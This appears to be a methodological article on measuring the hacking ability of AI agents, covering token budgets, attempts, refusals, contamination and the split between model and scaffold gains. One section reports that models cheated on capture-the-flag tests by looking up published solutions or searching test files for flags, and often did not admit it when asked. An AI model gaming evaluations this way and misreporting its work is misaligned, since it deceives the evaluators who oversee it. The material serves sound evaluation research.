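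The word "hardened" is also used for targets of very different difficulty. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet it broke into UK AISI's hardened network in every completed run. Irregular's hardest tests use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of those 226 challenges, but none in the top difficulty class, "Elite". A company network can follow good security practice and still be much easier to break into than a product at that level.

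### Choosing between steps and completions

Evaluators can score an agent on a range by the average number of steps it completes or by the share of its runs that reach the end. The following table compares the two scores for a simple agent that has the same chance p of completing each of 32 steps and stops at its first failure. On average, this agent completes p + p² + … + p^32 steps.

| Chance per step | Average steps completed | Runs that finish |
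|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

For weak agents, the average number of steps completed is a better score than the number of full completions. The first two rows differ clearly in average steps, but ten runs at 90% would usually produce no completions, and ten runs at 95% would produce none about one time in eight. If only completions counted, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 would have tied at zero on The Last Ones. Counting only completions also hid the partial progress that Irregular saw from GPT-5.3-Codex.

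Averages become misleading when steps differ in difficulty. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and three of its ten runs completed all 32. The other seven must therefore have averaged

(10 × 22 − 3 × 32)/7 ≈ 18 steps

That is only slightly better than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three runs that finished, which suggests that an obstacle past the halfway point stopped most runs and that the remaining steps were manageable for an agent that got past it. The average of 22 doesn't describe either the finished or the unfinished runs well. Grouping the steps into larger stages helps a little, but some stages are still harder than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the steps of The Last Ones into nine milestones.

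Completions are the right score for judging whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. An attacker who completes 31 steps but fails to reach the database has not stolen it, though partial access can do serious damage in a real company. Completions also suit a range like Zero Energy, which has no planned route to divide into steps. Where a planned route exists, a tester can report both completions and steps completed. The tester should also give the number of runs, since three completions in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

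When every run succeeds, further improvement can show up in time and cost but not in either score. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every run on Zero Energy, but the newer model took just over a third as long.

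## Keeping results from different years comparable

GPT-4o scored 12.5% in one Cybench test in 2024 and 27.5% in another, which allowed more steps and more attempts. That 15-point difference is almost as large as the gain from GPT-4o to o1 in the second test. Comparing scores from different years can therefore falsely suggest progress or hide it if the tests had different limits.

### Larger budgets

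Until late 2025, testers had little reason to allow long runs. Many models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from a mistake, so a larger budget mostly just increased the cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how that changed. UK AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their own private tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns, or rounds of the agent's loop. Both condensed older material during long runs.

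Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also benefited, but less. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

In an example from UK AISI, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget grows 25-fold, or log₂(25) ≈ 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens.

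At UK AISI's limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few approached $100. Testing becomes expensive because runs are repeated. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

The two organisations could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, and their samples were too small for precise success rates. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later paper from UK AISI, found the same pattern. It tested ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models solved more of the tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens on the ones they could solve. The gains in reliability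 and in the number of tasks solved were largest on the hardest tasks, where a small token budget is most likely to hide them.

If a model's success rate is still climbing when its token budget runs out, the budget is probably too small. This is a better sign than the number of runs that exhaust the budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. But its success rate had barely risen as it used more of its budget, and the analysis concluded that raising the limit to 5 million tokens would add almost nothing.

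### Fixed budgets and open budgets

A fixed token cap keeps test conditions the same from year to year, which is why UK AISI still uses 2.5 million tokens for its time horizons. But it understates what newer models can do, and increasingly so as models get better at using long runs. An open budget better shows what a model can do, but differences in scores can then come from larger budgets as well as better models. If each doubling of the token budget adds 5 points to a model's score, a tester who gives an old model 2 million tokens and a new one 50 million could see a gap of more than 20 points between two equally good models.

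Testers can get most of both benefits by running every model with a large budget and recording when each success occurs. To find the score at a smaller budget, they count every later success as a failure. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, did this for Cybench, using money instead of tokens:

| Model | Stopped at $0.80 per attempt | Full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
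| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 36 points at the lower budget and by 20 at the higher one. The agents did not know their budgets, so they would probably have behaved the same way under the lower one. This method can estimate results at lower budgets, but it can't show what an old model would have done with more tokens than it received.

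As prices fall, a fixed dollar limit also gives newer models far more text to work with. At the $30 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4 input in 2023, 50 million tokens would have cost at least $1,500. A dollar limit suits a study of what an attacker can afford, but a token limit is better for studying the models themselves.

### Attempts and the cost of a success

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is

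1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65%

If one study reports the first figure and a later study reports the second, the agent appears to have improved by 55 points even though it hasn't changed.

The effect on a whole test is usually smaller. In US AISI's tests, o1 solved an average of 34.5% of Cybench challenges per attempt, and 45% at least once in ten attempts. If its chance had been 34.5% on every challenge, it would have solved almost 99% of them in ten attempts. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) adds that repeated attempts help only when they differ and are based on sound reasoning.

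The remedy is to publish the number of attempts and successes for each task. If an agent succeeded c times in n attempts, a reader can estimate its score for any smaller number of attempts k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, pass@3 is 1 − 84/120, or 30%.

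Attempts also cost money, so Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Take one model that succeeds 20% of the time at $2 a run, and another that succeeds 50% of the time at $10 a run:

$2 / 0.2 = $10 per success

$10 / 0.5 = $20 per success

The second model would rank higher on an ordinary graph of success rates, and an attacker who gets only one chance would prefer it. But the first model costs half as much for an attacker who can retry freely.

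The cost per success also depends on the budget. A very small budget produces few successes, so each is expensive. The cost falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. UK AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, to avoid overspending. That is sensible for saving money, but a tester who stops there will miss the late successes that show the most a model can do. Kassianik and colleagues calculated that raising the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the average cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. The extra challenges solved at the higher limit cost about $4.60 each.

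### Refusals and safeguards

Many models refuse to help with hacking, and a refusal counts as a failure because it produces no flag. Kassianik and colleagues gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges, for 117 attempts. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 before running a single command and scored 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2% on the same challenges.

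Verification may not explain the whole change, since the runs were on different dates and OpenAI may have changed its service in between. The score of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. Still, a graph that included Sol's first score would show the scores of OpenAI's models dropping sharply between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Sol also had the lowest cost per success in the comparison, at $0.42, because refusals cost almost nothing.

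Leaving refusals out of the calculation creates the opposite error, overstating the model's ability. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 77 of the 78 attempts that remained after its 39 refusals, or 99%, but it scored 85.5% once the account had been verified. Kassianik and colleagues counted a refusal only when the attempt failed, so leaving out refusals removes only failures.

A better solution is to test with the safeguards off, if the developer allows it. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that an official comparison tested closed American models this way, although their public versions have safeguards. These scores measure a model's ability and should be graphed separately from scores with safeguards on, which measure what a customer can get from it.

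### When a developer removes the skill

Testers cannot undo a choice made during training the way they can turn off a safeguard. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in its own apps and for developers, and said it would publish the model for anyone to download by 4 November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that hacking ability rose as it trained the model on a broad mix of data. To limit misuse of the downloadable version, it removed material related to cyberattacks at two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks.

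Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to run code of its choosing on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
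| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% and put the released model behind DeepSeek's instead of ahead of it, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The test is private, so outsiders can't check the figures, but the comparison is valuable because few developers publish scores for a model with and without such a change.

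The 81% figure is right for a graph of what people can download, while 90.5% is better for a graph of how fast training methods improve hacking ability. Most developers publish only the first kind of figure, so a slowdown in the scores of released models could reflect developers' caution rather than a technical limit. Scores can also be biased in the other direction, because some developers train special versions for security work, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

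### Agents that look up the answer

Old capture-the-flag challenges have published solutions, and an agent with internet access can find them. In November 2025 CAISI, the American government centre that succeeded US AISI, reported finding three cases in its old test records in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge with the help of an online solution, and one in which o3 had. None of the other models it checked had succeeded this way. If only the newest models can find the answers, their scores will overstate how much hacking ability has improved.

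The problem was much larger when Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models web search tools and 23 Cybench challenges of medium difficulty. They checked the transcripts using an AI judge, a search for suspicious commands and human reviewers. When the models had no instructions about cheating, 78 of their 210 successes (37%) involved looking for a published solution or searching the test's files for the flag. Excluding these successes lowered the average score from 41.5% to 26.1%.

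Subtracting the tainted successes goes too far, however, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the challenge honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues ran the same challenges again with an instruction not to look for the flag or a solution:

| Model | Solved, no instruction | Of those, solved honestly | Solved honestly when instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
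| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 |

The second column suggests that GPT-5.5 was more than seven times as good as GPT-5.4, while the last column suggests it was about twice as good, which is close to what the raw scores showed. A clear instruction therefore takes no extra work and gives a better estimate than a correction made afterwards.

Even after a sterner warning, eight of the 22 models had successes that involved cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat, and that models often failed to admit it when asked. The rate of attempts, whether or not they worked, ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes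 a score, and believes that no successful cheating has affected its published results.

Cutting off the internet is the most reliable protection, but it leaves the model with less help than it would have in practice. Human players routinely search for techniques, and a real attacker's agent would too.

### Solutions in the training data

A model that has read a solution in training can use it without internet access. Comparing results on old and new challenges is one way to look for this. For *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in five live contests held in 2025, whose challenges had no published solutions. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each running in two scaffolds with three attempts per challenge, solved 6.3% of the live challenges on average. They solved 14.4% of the older challenges in NYU CTF Bench.

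Contamination could explain this, but so could harder live challenges. Lee and colleagues found that a contest-rating website gave the two groups broadly similar weights, but those weights measure difficulty only crudely. When they told agents not to use prior knowledge of the old challenges, the average score for two models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The drop is also weak evidence, because the instruction could have discouraged agents from using legitimate knowledge.

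Contamination does little harm to measurements of progress if it inflates every model's score by the same factor. If it doubled every score, a model three times as good as another would still score three times as high. But inflation that grows over time would exaggerate progress, and later models have had more chances to read each solution. In Lee and colleagues' results, the old challenges inflated the three models' scores by similar factors, between 2.2 and 2.4. However, the live scores work out to only 9 to 17 solved challenges out of 176 for each combination of model and scaffold, which is too few to reveal a modest trend.

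Transcripts can also help. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that a record of an agent's actions can show which successes it earned, while statistics for a whole test can't. A flag that appears before the agent has done the necessary work is suspicious, but it is much harder to detect when an agent remembers a technique and applies it step by step.

### Broken tasks and retired models

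Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing or a server won't start. Lee and colleagues found faults in 26 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, even though its makers had checked the set by hand. Other tasks are too easy by accident. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that they could access. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

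Tasks are worth checking if no model ever solves them, or if weak models solve them more often than strong ones. Technical failures are worth checking too. MiniMax M3 lost six of its 117 attempts on Cybench to connection errors and similar faults, which could have lowered its score by up to 5 points.

Repairing a test means its old and new scores can no longer be compared directly. If the old transcripts survive, testers can drop the faulty tasks from every model's results or regrade them. Otherwise they have to rerun the old models, which may be impossible. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was withdrawn during Lee and colleagues' study, so one of their experiments covers only the other two models. Most outside researchers also can't use the original GPT-4, the baseline for this period.

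Before a company withdraws a model, testers can run it and its successor on the same test, then compare the successor with later models. Each comparison adds uncertainty. If two successive comparisons each have a standard error of 8 points, the combined change has a standard error of √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. Downloadable models make better reference points because no company can withdraw the copies that researchers hold. For example, researchers can still run Llama 3.1 405B on a repaired or newly written test.

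### What a result must report

- The exact model version, the test date, and any known training that added or removed hacking skills.
- The limits on tokens, steps, time and money, with the success rate at several smaller budgets.
- The number of attempts and successes for each task, and the cost per success.
- Refusals and technical errors, counted separately, and whether safeguards were on.
- Whether the agent had internet access, what the instructions said about looking up solutions, and who checked the transcripts.
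- The version of the test, when its tasks and solutions became public, and which tasks the testers repaired or removed.
- The score of at least one earlier model in the same set-up.

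## Separating the model's gains from the tooling's gains

A hacking agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, and researchers have often changed both from one study to the next. On InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school hacking challenges, the best published score rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% in December 2024. Better tooling and repeated attempts produced much of that rise. In later studies of software engineering, the choice of model explained most of the differences between agents.

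### Four combinations

Suppose a developer replaces both the model and the scaffold of an agent, and its score rises from 20% to 75%. To find out what each change contributed, a tester also has to run the old model in the new scaffold and the new model in the old one. The results might look like this:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 45% | 75% |

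The total gain is 55 points. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 15 points and the model then adds 40. If the model changes first, it adds 25 and the scaffold then adds 30. The scaffold's share of the gain is therefore 27% in one order and 55% in the other, and neither order is more correct. They disagree because 15 of the points appear only when the two changes come together:

75 − 35 − 45 + 20 = 15

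It is more informative to report 25 points for the model alone, 15 for the scaffold alone and another 15 for combining them. Splitting the last 15 evenly between the model and the scaffold would be only a convention, since the test results don't show how to divide them.

Such a bonus is unsurprising, because a debugger is no use to a model that can't interpret its output, and a model that can plan a long attack gains little from that skill if the scaffold stops it after ten commands. Part of the bonus can also come from measuring in percentage points. The new scaffold alone multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 2.2, and the new model alone multiplies them by about 3.3. Multiplying the original odds by both gives a score of 64%, which reduces the unexplained bonus from 15 points to 11.

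The number of attempts is a third factor, and separating its effect requires testing eight combinations instead of four. Few studies test even four. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that research on agents routinely reports gains from scaffolds but rarely establishes how much of a gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

### Project Naptime

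One hacking study, Glazunov and Brand (2024), includes all four combinations. The researchers, from Google's security research team Project Zero, suspected that Meta's test CyberSecEval 2 was making models look weaker than they were. In Meta's test, the model received a whole program and had to give a single input that would break it, with no room to reason and no chance to try the input. Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps.

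On the buffer-overflow tests, the model has to write past the end of a block of memory to make the program print an otherwise impossible result. The average scores for one attempt, including partial credit, were:

| | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 71% |

Of the 70-point difference between the weakest and strongest pairings of model and scaffold, the better model alone accounts for one point and the better scaffold alone for three. The other 66 come from using both together. Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model must be capable enough to benefit from such tools, because it has to request the source code, write a working script, run the program and report the result without a serious mistake.

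That threshold may be lower than the table suggests. Naptime's prompt did not state that the model had to exploit a vulnerability, and the smaller models often failed to infer this. Adding one sentence that stated the requirement raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to as much as 72% over 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in the same way.

Naptime's best-known result is a rise from 5% to 100% on these tests. This compares Meta's published score for GPT-4 Turbo with the best of 20 attempts in Naptime. With 20 attempts in both set-ups, the rise is from 20% to 100%.

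A different set of tests, in which the model must crash a program, shows a smaller effect. Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended easy solution and gave both set-ups the same software for detecting crashes. (The detector by itself raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 12% to 26%, although the model was doing nothing differently.)

| | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
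|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27% | 22% | 32% | 58% |

With one attempt, the tools hardly helped GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini did slightly worse with them. With 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo gained 23 points and Gemini gained 26. The tools seem to have helped mainly by letting the models properly investigate a different idea in each attempt, whereas repeated answers to Meta's prompt soon stopped producing new successes.

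Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1% on the buffer-overflow tests with Meta's prompt and 40% in Naptime. Later in 2024, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, used the same model to find a flaw in SQLite (Willison, 2024). A tester who had seen only the 1% score would have had little reason to expect that discovery.

### InterCode-CTF from 40% to 95%

InterCode-CTF grew out of a general environment for testing whether models can write code, run it and correct it. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) first tried the environment on database queries, where GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 only when it could react to its mistakes. When the models had to answer in one go, GPT-4 solved 9.1% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 10.5%. With ten turns and feedback after each, GPT-4 solved 73.7% and GPT-3.5 47.3%.

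The hacking version came later in 2023, in *Language Agents as Hackers* by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 one attempt of up to ten turns at each of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. It solved 40, including 20 of the 33 on general skills, but only 4 of the 19 on cryptography and none of the four that involved exploiting a compiled program. Every success came within the first four turns. After that, GPT-4 tended to repeat its earlier commands with small changes.

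Three more results followed in 2024. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, compare them:

- **Google DeepMind, March, 29%.** Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 challenges. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), the largest version, Gemini Ultra 1.0, was only marginally better than Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model from Salesforce.
- **EnIGMA, September, 72%.** Abramovich and colleagues built this scaffold around interactive tools, which stay open and wait for further commands. It solved 72 of all 100 challenges, without repeated attempts.
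- **Palisade Research, December, 95%.** Turtayev and colleagues, who work at this non-profit, solved 81 of 85 challenges with up to five attempts at each. GPT-4o chose the commands, and the reasoning model o1-preview drew up a plan partway through.

Graphing these four results as a trend in hacking ability would be misleading. The drop after 2023 comes from switching from OpenAI's model to Google's, and the rise from 29% to 95% in nine months combines a different model with a new scaffold, extra attempts and a different selection of challenges.

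The choice of challenges alone changes the scores considerably. Palisade left out 15 challenges, 12 of which needed online material that the agent could not reach. GPT-4's 40 successes are 40% of 100 challenges but 47% of 85. If none of EnIGMA's 72 successes came from the 15 that Palisade dropped, EnIGMA would score 85% on the smaller set and trail Palisade by 11 points instead of 23. Palisade's agent also had five attempts, compared with one for EnIGMA.

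Palisade banned interactive tools and its agent still scored higher than EnIGMA, so an agent can do very well on these challenges without them. The tools may still have helped EnIGMA, but the two agents differ in so many other ways that only testing EnIGMA with and without the tools could settle this.

### The same models in the old scaffold

Turtayev and colleagues also ran several models in a copy of the 2023 scaffold, which gives a much cleaner comparison than the headline scores do. The table shows the number of challenges solved out of 85.

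| Model | 2023 scaffold, 1 attempt | 2023 scaffold, 10 attempts | New scaffold, 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 40 | 53 | – |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 26 | 43 | 79 |
| o1-preview | 49 | – | – |

GPT-4o did its own planning in the version that scored 79, so all the scores in its row come from the same model. Ten attempts raised its score from 26 to 43. The new scaffold raised it to 79 with only five attempts, so the tooling added at least 36 challenges beyond the gain from repeated attempts.

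In the 2023 scaffold, GPT-4 solved 40 challenges and the newer GPT-4o solved 26. A tester who had kept that scaffold for consistency would have reported that OpenAI's models were getting worse at hacking. In the new scaffold, GPT-4o solved 79. We can't say how much of the rise from 40 to 79 came from the model, because we don't have GPT-4's score in the new scaffold.

The changes to the scaffold were all ordinary. The 2023 version showed the model only its last five commands and the first 500 characters of each output. Palisade's version showed the whole history and up to 3,500 characters per output, allowed 30 turns, and included the programs that the model kept trying to use. It also used an established method called ReAct, in which the model writes down a thought before each command. A more complex design that explored several lines of attack at once and kept the most promising did no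 better.

To see which changes mattered, Turtayev and colleagues undid them one at a time, starting from 81 solved challenges:

- Reading commands the 2023 way, instead of having the model reply in a fixed format: 73.
- Ten turns instead of 30: 77.
- No extra software, no plan, or a ten-second limit on commands: 78 in each case.
- A plan from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview: 79.

The largest loss came from undoing the change to how the scaffold parses the model's commands. Parsing failures may also explain why GPT-4o did so badly in the 2023 scaffold. The other losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. The losses also need not add up to the total gain, because two changes can prevent the same failure, and undoing only one of them then has little effect. For example, if the turn limit is lowered, an agent that runs out of turns on one attempt may still finish on the next.

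With o1-preview still doing the planning, the new scaffold solved 71 challenges when GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, replaced GPT-4o. In the old scaffold, o1-preview solved 49, although it had only one attempt.

Contamination could have inflated these scores. An agent built on GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted flags that belonged to other challenges, which suggests that parts of the set were in its training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them so quickly that those challenges may just be easy. Without those nine, the result is still 95% (72 of 76). However, this check would not detect an agent that remembered how to solve a challenge but not its flag.

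The rise to 95% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o could already solve most high-school challenges and that earlier tests had not elicited this ability, but poor evidence of how fast models improved between 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's results cover a single family of models, Claude, which went from solving under a quarter of the challenges to nearly all of them in less than a year. Anthropic also wrote new challenges to check that Claude had not just memorised the old ones. If Anthropic's scaffold and number of attempts stayed roughly the same, better models produced most of that rise.

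### Cheap improvements to a fixed model

An attacker who downloads a model can keep improving the agent around it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured how far this could go on a small budget. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which anyone can download, and did not let it learn from published solutions or a stronger model. It solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF challenges held out for testing in one attempt.

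Eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing under $36, was enough to raise the score by more than 40% of its original value, to above 81%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again. This worked better than simply repeating the attempt, which suggests that even pass@k can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

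Part of the gain, though, comes from comparing one attempt with several. An attacker facing a live system that locks the account after a few failures has to improve the agent beforehand. Wei and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on a separate set of practice challenges. In one, the model redesigned its own workflow, which produced some better versions but very uneven results. In the other, they trained the model further on 33 of its own successful runs, and it improved on the test challenges too. The second method changes the model rather than the scaffold, so a cheap improvement doesn't always come from better tooling.

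UK AISI has measured the effect of changing only the scaffold. Its staff spent two weeks improving an agent built on a leading model. They refined the agent's instructions and command-line tool, and changed its design to handle longer tasks. The success rate, averaged over at least ten runs per task, rose by nearly 10 percentage points under the same limit of 2.5 million tokens.

The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a non-optimised scaffold needed. This is a nearly eightfold saving, equivalent to about three doublings of the token budget. Testers can use this kind of improvement to get a higher score with the same number of tokens or the same score with fewer, and a graph that shows only one of these will miss part of what tooling contributes.

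UK AISI's account is unclear about whether its staff tuned and scored the agent on the same tasks. The main text gives the gain on a "development set", while the graph's caption refers to tuning on a separate set of tasks. If the staff used the same tasks for both, the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

### Whether better models need less tooling

Chauvin predicted in his account of the 2023 experiment that much of the work of building scaffolds would soon disappear. He argued that once models could locate any point in an image, a scaffold would only have to send screenshots and pass on clicks and keystrokes. If he was right, tooling should explain less of the difference between agents as models improve.

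The longest record comes from software engineering, where UK AISI compared the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best combination of model and specialised scaffold available at the same time. The specialised scaffold's advantage was largest in late 2024, when it raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap narrowed in later results, though UK AISI cautions that the test may be close to saturation, or that scaffold builders may need time to catch up with each new model.

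*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, also points to a narrowing gap between scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. With Opus 4.5, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python scored within a percentage point of a far more elaborate one.

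The gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about four for Opus. Saturation does not fully explain this, because the gap also narrowed in terms of odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success were 2.3 times as high with the best scaffold as with the worst, compared with 1.3 times for Opus. But the earlier gap may mix results from two models that were both called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Anthropic's results, their scores on this test differ by almost 16 points, which is most of the 20-point gap that the survey attributes to scaffolds.

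In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) used statistics to separate the effects of models and scaffolds across 166 public runs of the same test. In the full data, models accounted for 53% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 38%, and particular pairings of the two for the other 9%. Those shares are unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, their effects can't be separated.

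Bulut therefore also analysed 35 runs in which every model had at least two scaffolds and every scaffold at least two models. In those runs, the model's share was 81%, the scaffold's 14% and the pairing's 5%. With so few runs, the scaffold's true share could be from 2% to 39%. A second test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, gave a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4%.

These shares depend on which agents are in the sample. A public leaderboard that covers three years includes both weak and strong models, which increases the share explained by the choice of model. Among models released in the same month, scaffolds would probably explain more. Pairings can also have large effects in particular cases, even though their overall share is small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

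The best direct evidence against Chauvin's expectation comes from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as finding and combining information. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. This prediction held only at the easiest level. At the next level, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points.

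These findings are compatible if the value of tooling depends on how hard the task is for the model. As a model improves, it needs less help with the tasks in any fixed test, so scaffolds make less difference to its score. On harder tasks, it may still be able to succeed only with good tools, as GPT-4 Turbo was on the buffer-overflow tests in 2024. Tooling could therefore matter less every year on existing tests but as much as ever for the hardest attacks that models can manage.

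### General coding agents as hackers

By 2026, many people no longer had to build a scaffold for hacking, because general coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code could already run commands, edit files and keep track of long sessions. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code a set of challenges from an earlier study, in which people with AI assistance had almost never solved the harder ones. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance. As Chauvin predicted, the integration work has largely disappeared for the user, though these agents work mainly through the terminal rather than screenshots.

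Even with ready-made agents, the choice of scaffold affects the score. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5 in three general coding agents on 104 web-hacking challenges, twice each. They changed the flags for every run so that memorised ones were useless.

| Scaffold | First pass | Second pass | Either pass | Both passes | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
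| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

Codex led by at least 12 challenges in each pass, but it used about twice as many tokens as OpenCode. Two passes with OpenCode cost $23.86 and solved 67 challenges between them, three fewer than a single $27.71 pass with Codex. Much of Codex's lead may come from spending more on each attempt. Pi's score fell by 12 from one pass to the next with nothing changed, so a comparison based on a single pass could easily mislead.

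Dhakal and colleagues also tried adding security instructions to Codex, and neither version improved its score. Scaffolds designed for hacking still had some advantage over Codex when both used similar models. But replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 improved plain Codex substantially, and in some comparisons this improvement was larger than the scaffolds' advantage.

Results on harder targets also depend on the scaffold. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compares how well Claude Code and OpenCode exploit flaws in the kernel, the core of an operating system, using the same Claude model for both on each platform. Claude Code succeeded in 31 of 70 matched cases and OpenCode in 20. If the two were equally good, a result this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. Claude Code's whole advantage came from Linux, where it succeeded in 26 cases and OpenCode in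 14. On Windows, OpenCode succeeded in six cases and Claude Code in five when both started with an input that triggered the flaw. Without that input, both failed all 20 Windows tasks, so neither scaffold could compensate for the model's limits.

In both studies, the scaffold with the highest score came from the model's own developer. That could be because the developer knows how to build a good scaffold for its model, or because it trains the model to work in that scaffold. *DCAS* (2026) provides evidence that such training matters. Every model it tested with extra training for coding agents did worse in at least one scaffold that its training had not used. These models' scores also varied much more between scaffolds than those of the models they were built from.

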